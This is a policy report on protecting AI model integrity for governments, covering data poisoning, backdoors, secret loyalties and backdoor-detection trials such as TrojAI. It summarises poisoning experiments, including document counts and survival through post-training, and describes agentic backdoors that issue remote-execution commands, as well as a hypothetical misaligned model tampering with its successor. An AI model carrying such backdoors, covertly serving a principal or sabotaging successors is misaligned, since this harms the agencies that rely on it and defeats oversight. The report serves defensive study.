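# Protecting the Integrity of AI Models: What Governments Need to Invest In, and What Underinvestment Costs

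## What model integrity means for a government

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. The weights determine how the model responds to a question, an image or a stream of sensor readings. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. A model has integrity if nobody has secretly or improperly altered its weights, training data or surrounding systems. The term comes from information security, where a record or program has integrity if it is still what its owner believes it to be.

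Model integrity matters to governments because their staff already use models for daily work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Much of this work relies on a few commercial models, so one altered model could affect many offices at once.

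Tampering can also be harder to detect in a model than in ordinary software. Programmers can read a program's instructions and spot a line that should not be there. A model learns its behaviour from training data, so a malicious change may be spread across billions of weights instead of contained in a line that an inspector could find.

### How developers make a model, and what an attacker can change

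Work on a model begins with design, when engineers choose the architecture (the arrangement of calculations through which every input passes), write the training software and decide how to filter the data. An attacker with access at this point could plant errors that slow the whole project, or replace a data filter with a less accurate one. The weaker filter would affect the model only later, when it lets bad data through.

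The next stage is data collection. Developers scrape public websites and code repositories, buy datasets from commercial suppliers, pay people to label examples and, increasingly, generate text with other models. At this stage an attacker can carry out data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker does not have to break into any system and may only need to publish the material where a scraper will collect it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, emphasises this point most. Poisoning can work without access to a protected system, which a conventional cyber operation usually requires, and without a human reader, which propaganda requires.

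In pre-training, the long first stage, the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights as the model processes trillions of word fragments. Poisoned data collected earlier affects the model at this stage, though the attacker cannot control whether the data survived the filters or taught the model what the attacker intended. An intruder inside the developer's network could also edit the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits a minor worry because weights set to zero are easy to see, and random noise makes the model's error rate jump compared with the snapshots that developers routinely save. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The swap is hard to detect because the substitute performs well, and because legitimate training constantly changes the weights, leaving no fixed reference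 copy to compare against until training stops.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable product, using smaller sets of example answers and human ratings of its responses. Most of this data is private, so an attacker generally needs an insider, who can read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than material from the open web, though this is only a plausible guess.

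At deployment, the model is loaded onto servers, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and often with document search. An attacker can swap the weights file at this stage too, rewrite the system prompt, or plant false documents in the collections the system searches. Planted documents corrupt the answers without changing the weights, so a definition of integrity has to cover the surrounding systems.

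Updating a model exposes most of the earlier stages to tampering again. Some developers train on user feedback, so a group of users could corrupt a model by coaxing bad answers out of it and rating them highly. A compromised model that helps write the code or training data for its successor could pass the tampering on.

### Integrity beside confidentiality and availability

Security engineers usually name three goals for any system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it fails if a foreign service copies the weights of a model that a defence ministry runs on a classified network. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and it fails if a flood of hostile traffic shuts down a data centre and a benefits office cannot process claims. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authorisation, and it fails if somebody tampers with the model that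 intelligence analysts use, making it understate an adversary's forces. The analysts notice no theft or outage, so they go on reading the briefings.

Suppliers have stronger commercial reasons to pursue some of these goals than others. An outage costs a supplier revenue the same day, and stolen weights give a competitor or a hostile state an expensive asset. But a customer who cannot tell an altered model from a sound one cannot choose to pay extra for the sound one. This is the basic economic reason to expect that suppliers will spend too little on integrity if governments leave it to them.

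Security research has also been uneven. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the field's most influential framework, covers only theft of the weights and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no equivalent framework. Their complaint is already slightly out of date, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, includes integrity among its objectives and treats poisoned inputs as part of the threat.

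Measures against theft also help against tampering, since a thief and a saboteur often need the same access. Openly published models are the clearest example of where this overlap ends. An agency that downloads one doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it still needs to know that its copy matches the original and that the original was clean. RAND's observation that guarding particular copies has no further value once a developer has released a model's weights to the public is therefore true only for secrecy.

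### Sabotage and subversion

Model sabotage is tampering that makes a model less accurate, less able to carry out long tasks, or slower and more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne consider it fairly easy to catch, because developers measure performance all the time. That seems right for a general decline, but a loss confined to one subject that no benchmark covers, such as a single class of radar image, could go unnoticed for much longer. They also doubt that states would bother with sabotage yet, but expect this to change once AI becomes central to weapons, just as nuclear equipment was important enough to be attacked with the Stuxnet malware.

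Model subversion is tampering that makes a model serve the attacker's interests. It takes three main forms.

Systematic bias is a slant across many answers, for instance in favour of a foreign ruling party. Attackers can already produce it, and evaluators can already detect it by asking many politically sensitive questions and comparing the replies, because the slant needs no trigger to appear. The difficulty is agreeing on what a neutral answer would be, and a government that grades models for neutrality will soon be accused of bias itself.

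A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a random string or a feature of the setting. For example, a coding model might write sound code except in what looks like a federal contractor's repository, where it adds subtle flaws. A drone might fly normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, and then fail to engage. A careful attacker can design the trigger to require two signals at once, one of which never occurs in the developer's own tests. Poisoning experiments in the past few years have repeatedly shown that backdoors are feasible.

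A secret loyalty is a form of subversion in which a model covertly favours a particular person, company or state, known as the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) classifies these loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model acts. Activation ranges from a single password to a constant search for chances to help the principal, and action ranges from one fixed output to whatever the model judges most useful. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects barely differs from a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne use the term only for the broad end, where the model schemes without any trigger. This difference in usage explains why some authors call secret loyalties feasible and others call them a future danger.

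Researchers have built narrow secret loyalties in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small and medium-sized open models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of those that did not. A plain backdoor was far easier to install and worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. It is not yet known whether anyone can build a broad secret loyalty with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the intelligence and awareness for it. But they also point out that the same kind of poisoning that gives today's model a crude bias could give a more capable one something closer to a strategy, so their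 judgement becomes less reassuring with each generation of models.

Two borderline cases help to clarify these definitions. Suppose a company's chief executive, who has full authority over training, orders staff to build in a secret loyalty to himself. The change is authorised, but it still violates integrity because it is secret. A preference that the developer publishes in the model's specification would not, because buyers who dislike it can read it and choose another model. The second case occurred in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company called this unintended. The *Research Agenda* requires intent for a secret loyalty, so an accident of this kind falls outside its definition, whereas the wording of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*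 (2026) requires only that the model serve somebody's interests without disclosure. An investigator needs to know whether the behaviour was intended, but an agency relying on the model's answers has the same problem either way.

### The roles of the state

A government most often faces this problem as a customer. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, signed agreements covering ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each that same year with four frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time). A customer usually sees little more than a model's answers. It can write conditions into the contract, and it can buy from several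 developers so that one compromised supplier does not affect every user.

An agency that runs a model on its own machines takes on more of the protection work because it holds the weights and must guard them. If it trains the model further on its own files, it becomes the developer for that stage, and its own staff could be insider threats. A state that builds a model from scratch must protect every stage, but it also has the full training records that a customer lacks.

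States also pay for research, particularly where companies see little profit in it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. States also publish standards, through bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and can compel disclosure. FAI cites a 2023 executive order that required companies building the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government.

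These roles can conflict. FAI argues that every US body now able to test frontier models for hidden loyalties belongs to the executive branch, which also buys the models, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law. Such a body has good reason to look for loyalty to China or to the developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to its own superiors. FAI proposes that Congress set up its own evaluator. Its evidence is an analogy with White House pressure on social media companies during the pandemic, which lower courts found probably coercive before the Supreme Court reversed them on standing without deciding the merits. The analogy is far from proof that any official has tried to corrupt a model, but the incentive FAI describes is real, so a list of possible attackers must include the government itself.

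### Attackers and the RAND scale

Banerjee and Aarne regard foreign states as the most likely attackers. States have the money, the motive and a record of attacking industrial control systems, and fear of exposure and retaliation only partly restrains them. The next group is insiders, who may be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, ideologues or employees with a grievance. Senior executives deserve separate attention because they can often override the controls that bind everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case, in which the leader of an AI project builds military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Terrorist groups might try simpler attacks, such as crudely poisoning public data. The last possible attacker is a model whose goals have drifted from its developer's intentions and which tampers with its successor. Thiergart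 and colleagues class a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of attackers because theft and ransomware pay better. Hershkovitz includes them, along with commercial competitors and groups with few resources. The lists differ because they cover different kinds of attack. Reliably corrupting a frontier model is expensive and hard to profit from, while contaminating a public dataset or a shared model may cost very little. Government offices use those datasets and shared models too.

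Most authors compare attackers using RAND's scale, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operation that a system at each level could probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the full definitions.

| Level | Operation it should stop | People | Duration | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
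| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | About 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | About 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The figures describe a single operation rather than an attacker's total resources. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, so a system built to SL3 would regularly face operations it could not stop. The figures are also rough points on a continuum, and the experts RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can do.

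Banerjee and Aarne propose reusing RAND's scale for integrity, starting with protection at SL3. A shared vocabulary is worth having, but the scale needs some care here because RAND designed it around attackers who break in and steal something. Someone who poisons a public website never enters the developer's network, and may succeed on an SL1 budget against a company with SL4 defences. Insiders are also hard to place on the scale. RAND puts them at SL3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate, but an executive who can waive the controls might defeat a system that would hold off a foreign intelligence service.

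### What investment covers

For the higher levels of integrity, skilled staff may be scarcer than money. They are hard to find because the work requires expertise in both security and machine learning. Banerjee and Aarne note that teams that are good at breaking into networks usually know little about attacking machine learning, and that machine learning specialists rarely have the tradecraft of an intelligence service.

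Some protections take so long to put in place that a fairly cheap early decision can be worth more than a large emergency budget. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. Their draft concentrates on the work that would make this impossible if it started late, such as constructing secure buildings and adding security features to AI chips. Those features take years to develop, and customers can't influence them once the manufacturer's design phase is over. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view about staff vetting and supplier checks, and advise organisations that may one day need the top security levels to plan for these now.

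Legal powers are the part of model protection that only a state can supply. A private company can interview a job applicant's referees, but it cannot check the applicant against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be enough at SL5, or whether developers would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new statute. Competition law raises a similar but smaller problem, because rival developers may hesitate to tell each other about poisoning attacks without explicit permission.

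How much of each to buy, and how soon, depends on several kinds of evidence, each with limits. An experiment can prove that an attack works on a given model, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attempts it. Trials of detection methods tend to overstate how well the methods work, because they test them against tampering that researchers thought of and planted. Engineering designs describe what protection would require, but whether it would hold is an estimate until somebody builds the system and attacks it. Records of real incidents undercount badly. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Economic models make assumptions about losses explicit, and expert rankings pool judgement where data are missing, but both are only as good as their inputs. Budgets record what a government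 planned to spend but don't measure the protection it got. Comparisons with other regulated industries can show whether rules and early spending reduced later losses there, but they are useful only if those industries are similar enough to AI. The claim that spending too little now makes later incidents more expensive needs support from several of these sources, because it combines a likelihood of attack, a cost of failure and an effect of spending, and no single kind of evidence measures all three.

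## Experiments that corrupt models through their training data

Until 2025, data-poisoning researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text that an outsider could not plausibly plant even 0.1 per cent of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch.

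The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each dataset and ran every combination three times. The documents taught the models a deliberately simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To score the attack, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text. A rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

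The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The number of documents needed therefore stayed nearly constant while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold. The poisoned share of the data fell from 0.0035 per cent of tokens for the smallest models to 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The experiment covers only one behaviour and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it does not establish the common claim that 250 documents can corrupt any model.

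Souly and colleagues also tested whether their finding applied to attacks that do something other than produce gibberish. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, that number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size,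 so an attacker would need only about three to five more poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger. They caution that other formulas would fit the same points.

### Whether the behaviour survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pre-training matters to a government only if it is still present after post-training. Souly and colleagues tested this for the German backdoor but not for the gibberish models. After Pythia was trained on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack almost never worked. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 per cent. The test favoured the defender, though, because the corrective examples addressed exactly the behaviour the backdoor produced. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted could not target the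 examples so precisely.

In an earlier study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family backdoors that made it, for example, insert vulnerabilities into code. These backdoors, by contrast, persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, according to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results. But the researchers installed the behaviour directly by fine-tuning, as an insider could, so the study left open whether an outsider who can only publish text on the web could do the same.

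In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1 per cent of models' pre-training data. Three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training, and the one that made models produce gibberish persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack, meant to switch off a model's refusals, mostly failed. This is somewhat reassuring, since post-training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

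The strongest evidence so far that backdoors can survive post-training concerns agents, models that carry out actions on a computer as well as writing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of post-training on clean data. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine. When the trigger was an ordinary detail in the user's own request, the largest model issued the command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to get the agent to read, the 32-attempt figure fell to 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the models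 almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability.

Post-training on clean data even made the backdoor more effective. In the middle-sized model, with the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 2.9 per cent straight after pre-training to 55.9 per cent after the next stage. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had learned the association early but could not act on it until the developer's own examples taught it the format agents use. An inspector who tested the model only between the two stages might well have missed the backdoor.

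These results required far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1 per cent corresponds to roughly 500,000 in this experiment. The type of document also mattered. A cruder kind brought the largest model to only 3.2 per cent with the ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger alone, running each once. The model produced the command on 0.8 per cent of prompts with about 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500, compared with 20 per cent in a matching run at the full amount. The difference between the two low figures is probably noise, since the smaller amount did slightly better. The backdoor was still detectable at 2,500 documents, but an attacker could hardly have relied on it. Making a small model do something specific and useful to an attacker seems to require far more documents than making it produce gibberish.

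### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Several studies suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Bowen and colleagues on 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in every configuration. With the ordinary trigger, the final success rate was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. Individual runs varied widely, from 24 to 84 per cent for the middle size, so the increase with size is more reliable than the exact figures.

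Hu and colleagues gave every model the same data, so their figures show the effect of size alone. Developers usually increase data along with size, as Souly and colleagues did. A bigger model then learns more from each poisoned example but also processes more clean text. In the range Souly and colleagues tested, these two effects roughly cancelled out.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend after post-training. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival. Before post-training, the bias was about equally strong at every size. After ordinary instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

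The two experiments may disagree because they tested different kinds of behaviour. A general preference has no trigger, so it can appear in many ordinary conversations, and training on clean examples has many chances to weaken it. Clean examples never include the trigger for a hidden command, so training on them does not correct it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments also differ in model size and post-training data. Theory has not produced a single rule either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which replaces language with a simplified statistical model, derives scaling exponents that change from one regime to another. Buyers have no good reason to treat a model's size as protection, but it is too broad to say that larger models are always easier to poison.

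### Altering a finished coding model

An attacker who can get a model's weights can train the model directly, rather than hoping that a developer will train on poisoned web data. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear announced on X that she had planted a hidden vulnerability in an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account, adds that ten training examples were enough. The model then regularly wrote code that could let an outsider run commands remotely, including in subject areas the examples had not covered. Paxton-Fear also found large models easier to alter than small ones. Antipov gives no success rates, so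 the test is better evidence of how little such tampering costs than of how reliably it works.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that one person fine-tuned open-weight models to add malicious code whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Training each model took one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours. The models put the malicious code in all of their kernel edits and behaved normally on every other task he tried. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study from November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes the same danger further down the supply chain, where poisoned fine-tuning datasets or altered model files can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

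The experimenters controlled the training in the two tests on open-weight models, so the results are weak evidence about how easily an outsider could corrupt a commercial model from OpenAI or Google. They are more relevant to an agency that downloads an open model or has had a contractor fine-tune a model for it. The size of the original training dataset does not protect such an agency.

### How accurate would a data filter have to be?

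Banerjee and Aarne argue that even an extremely accurate data filter would not solve the problem of planted documents. They start from 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poisoned text, the attacker has to place a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. If it removes 99 per cent, the attacker needs 29 million. A frontier model with 5 trillion parameters, close to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, would train on 100 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The attacker's 287 million tokens would make up 0.00029 per cent of that dataset.

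The multiplication is right, but one of the inputs is too low. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which raises the results to 420 million tokens and 0.00042 per cent. The correction hardly affects the argument.

The choice of unit matters more to how effective the filter looks. If the absolute number of documents decides whether an attack works, as Souly and colleagues found, then the attacker's burden should also be measured in documents, and the filter has raised it from 250 to 250,000. Expressing that burden as a tiny percentage hides the increase. The extra work would probably deter a lone hobbyist but might not deter a state, because campaigns of this size already exist. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda and almost certainly aims to shape the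 answers of AI models.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never discards clean text, but real filters do. A filter that wrongly removed 1 per cent of a 100-trillion-token dataset would discard a trillion clean tokens, or about 2,400 for every poisoned token the attacker had placed. Developers who want capable models therefore have a reason to filter less strictly, which makes the 99.9 per cent figure optimistic.

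A further assumption is that each poisoned document has an independent chance of passing the filter. Documents in the same campaign tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or miss them all. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoned examples that looked so innocuous that they passed an AI checker that had full information about the attack. A filter offers no protection against such documents, so the attacker again needs only 250.

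The weakest step is the extrapolation from 13 billion parameters to 5 trillion, a factor of about 385, because the experiments covered only a factor of 22. About one token in 620,000 was poisoned in the 13-billion-parameter models, but the hypothetical frontier model would have about one in 240 million, a far lower proportion than any of these experiments tested.

The experiments also could not rule out that the number of documents an attacker needs grows slowly with model size. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the true threshold could have risen from just over 100 in the smallest models to almost 250 in the largest without showing up in the results. If it kept rising at that rate, an attacker would need about 1,500 documents for a model with 5 trillion parameters. Such fast growth is unlikely because models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar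 points in training, but slower growth remains possible. The table shows the consequences of these possibilities and of the older assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data.

| Number of documents needed as models and datasets grow | Needed at 5 trillion parameters | To place if a filter removes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 250 | 250,000 |
| Fastest growth compatible with the tests by Souly and colleagues | About 1,500 | About 1.5 million |
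| In proportion to the dataset | About 96,000 | About 96 million |

The experiments contradict the proportional assumption within the range they tested, so the last row would apply only if the pattern changed at larger scale. Under either of the other rows, a well-funded organisation could still carry out the attack.

But every row describes an attack meant to make the model produce gibberish, and a government has much more to fear from an agent that follows a hostile command. The only strong results of that kind required about 500,000 documents in a dataset a thousand times smaller than the hypothetical one, and nobody knows whether that number would grow, shrink or stay the same in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, though they lacked the resources to test this. They add that many developers now train on high-quality data between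 pre-training and post-training, with unknown effects on any earlier poisoning. The calculation supports the conclusion that a developer should not rely on filtering alone, but it does not establish that a few hundred web pages could subvert a frontier model.

### From the laboratory to a real attack

In all the pre-training experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them there. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in public comment sections would reach a training dataset, using simulated posts to avoid damaging live websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent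 of the pages carrying them then passed the filters of an open research dataset. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page would get it into the training data.

At those odds, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take around 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues suggest a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But the estimate is based on one open pipeline, and frontier developers keep theirs private. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, which need the fewest documents, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

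Real attackers also get much less feedback than researchers do. Researchers can train a model, measure the result, adjust the documents and try again. An outsider who plants text on the web may wait many months for a model trained on it, and may never learn whether a failed attempt was missed by the crawler, removed by a filter or undone in post-training. Testing the attack on a small open model would help only if the results carried over to a much larger one, and whether they would is the same unresolved question about scale.

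Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent writes out the malicious command, which does not necessarily cause damage. An agency that restricts what its agents can run, or requires a person to approve risky commands, might stop many of these attacks before they do harm. But even a very low success rate could be useful to an attacker if thousands of officials use the same agent every day, because the attacker may need to compromise only one machine.

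Few attempts outside the laboratory are publicly known. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models, although a security researcher had by then reportedly planted text that weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. DFRLab found material from the pro-Kremlin network in Common Crawl, along with signs that models had absorbed it, but this was openly published propaganda, not a hidden trigger. Semgrep also points out that nobody can yet reliably detect a backdoor in a model, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that models have not been poisoned.

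## Trials of methods for detecting and removing tampering

The US intelligence community spent years trying to build a reliable backdoor detector, which the field still lacks. IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and began work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to finding backdoors in finished models and concludes that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

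Both approaches are white-box tests, in which the tester has the weights and can observe the model's internal activity. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs, so it can miss a backdoor unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI focused on models that had already been trained and did little work on finding poisoned examples in datasets. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data, so they can inspect only the finished model.

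NIST and its partners ran the tests in rounds. For each round, they built a collection of models, some clean and some containing backdoors. They gave the research teams example models for developing detectors and kept a separate test set hidden. Each team submitted its detector as software, which NIST ran in a secure environment to see whether it could identify the hidden models that contained backdoors. The scores went on a public leaderboard, and outside researchers could also enter. Hiding the test models stopped teams from tuning their detectors to the answers, but detectors could still learn patterns specific to how the testers built the models. The testers were concerned enough about overfitting to analyse it separately.

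The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Language tasks followed in 2021: judging whether a text was positive or negative, picking out names, and answering questions. Later rounds covered object detection, agents that learn by trial and error, and security tools that look for malware in PDF files or for the network traffic of hijacked computers. TrojAI did not run a round on large language models until April 2024, after Meta's release of the LLaMA weights in 2023 made such tests possible. Most of TrojAI's findings therefore concern smaller, more specialised models.

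### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis is based on the idea that planting a backdoor leaves a statistical mark on a model's weights. The inspector gathers reference models of the same type as the suspect, labels them as clean or tampered, and reduces each to a short list of measurements, such as the spread of the weights in each layer or the size of the largest ones. These measurements should not depend on the order of the neurons within a layer, because shuffling neurons along with their connections changes the file but not the model's behaviour. The inspector then trains a small classifier to recognise which combinations of measurements go with tampering, and applies it to the suspect model. The method is fast and takes little computing power because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

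Weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which the teams had a reference set. It was much less effective on large, complex models, because the trace a backdoor left in the weights was too faint to detect statistically. The need for a reference set is also a practical obstacle. An agency could train hundreds of small image classifiers to calibrate a detector, but nobody is going to train hundreds of frontier language models for this.

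An agency that receives a fine-tuned version of a public model is in a better position, because it can compare that version with the original. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The inspector doesn't have to know the trigger, or even suspect that there is one, and never runs the model. To make the test harder, the experimenters added decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers. However, fine-tuning left the table that converts word fragments into numbers unchanged in every model tested, so the method may not work against an attacker who changes that table too.

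Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to the input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, an influential early method, does this for image classifiers. To test a model that sorts traffic signs, for example, an inspector picks one label, say "speed limit", and gathers clean photographs of other signs. An optimisation program adds the same patch to each photograph and adjusts its pixels, searching for the smallest patch that makes the model label nearly all of them "speed limit". The inspector repeats this for every label and compares the patches. In a clean model, each label should need a fairly large patch, because the patch has to override most of what the photograph shows. If one label needs only a few pixels, the program has probably found a planted trigger or something that works like one.

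This takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Their executive summary gives no accuracy figures for the comparison, so it doesn't provide an error rate that an agency could use in a screening plan.

Text is harder to search for triggers than images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the result improves, but it can't make a word slightly different. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments also allows 10²⁵ possible five-fragment triggers. And while a classifier has a fixed list of labels to try, a chatbot's bad behaviour could be almost any text.

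### Where the detectors fell short

Reese and colleagues point to attacks on language models in which the trigger is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than a particular string. They consider the space of possible inputs too large for the older methods to search. Calling those methods "obsolete" may be too strong, since the experiment on fine-tuned weights suggests that inspection can still be useful when a trusted original is available. But TrojAI did not produce a dependable detector for frontier models that have no clean original.

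A technique that worked on one type of model often failed on another. The general idea carried over, but the teams had to do significant work each time the programme moved to a new domain. An agency that buys a detector for the image models in its drones should not expect it to work on the language model that drafts its reports.

The programme also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A model that has seen cows only in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. A detector can therefore correctly flag a model as exploitable without showing whether anyone tampered with it. An agency deciding whether to deploy the model may not need to know if there was tampering, but the question matters a great deal if the agency is considering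 accusing a supplier.

Researchers also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Because the detectors performed worse on large models, this result is more reassuring about small classifiers than about chatbots.

### Probes, audits and checks of training data

Another white-box approach is to monitor a language model while it runs, using a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. To build one, researchers give the model two contrasting sets of inputs, record the activity each produces and calculate the direction in which the two differ. When the model is in use, the probe measures how far the model's activity lies in that direction, and a high score raises an alarm. In work that Lamerton and Roger review, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could detect sleeper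 agents like those of Hubinger and colleagues. It is still unclear whether probes would work on deceptive models that have been through adversarial training. These probes raise an alarm when the trigger is present, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one before purchase.

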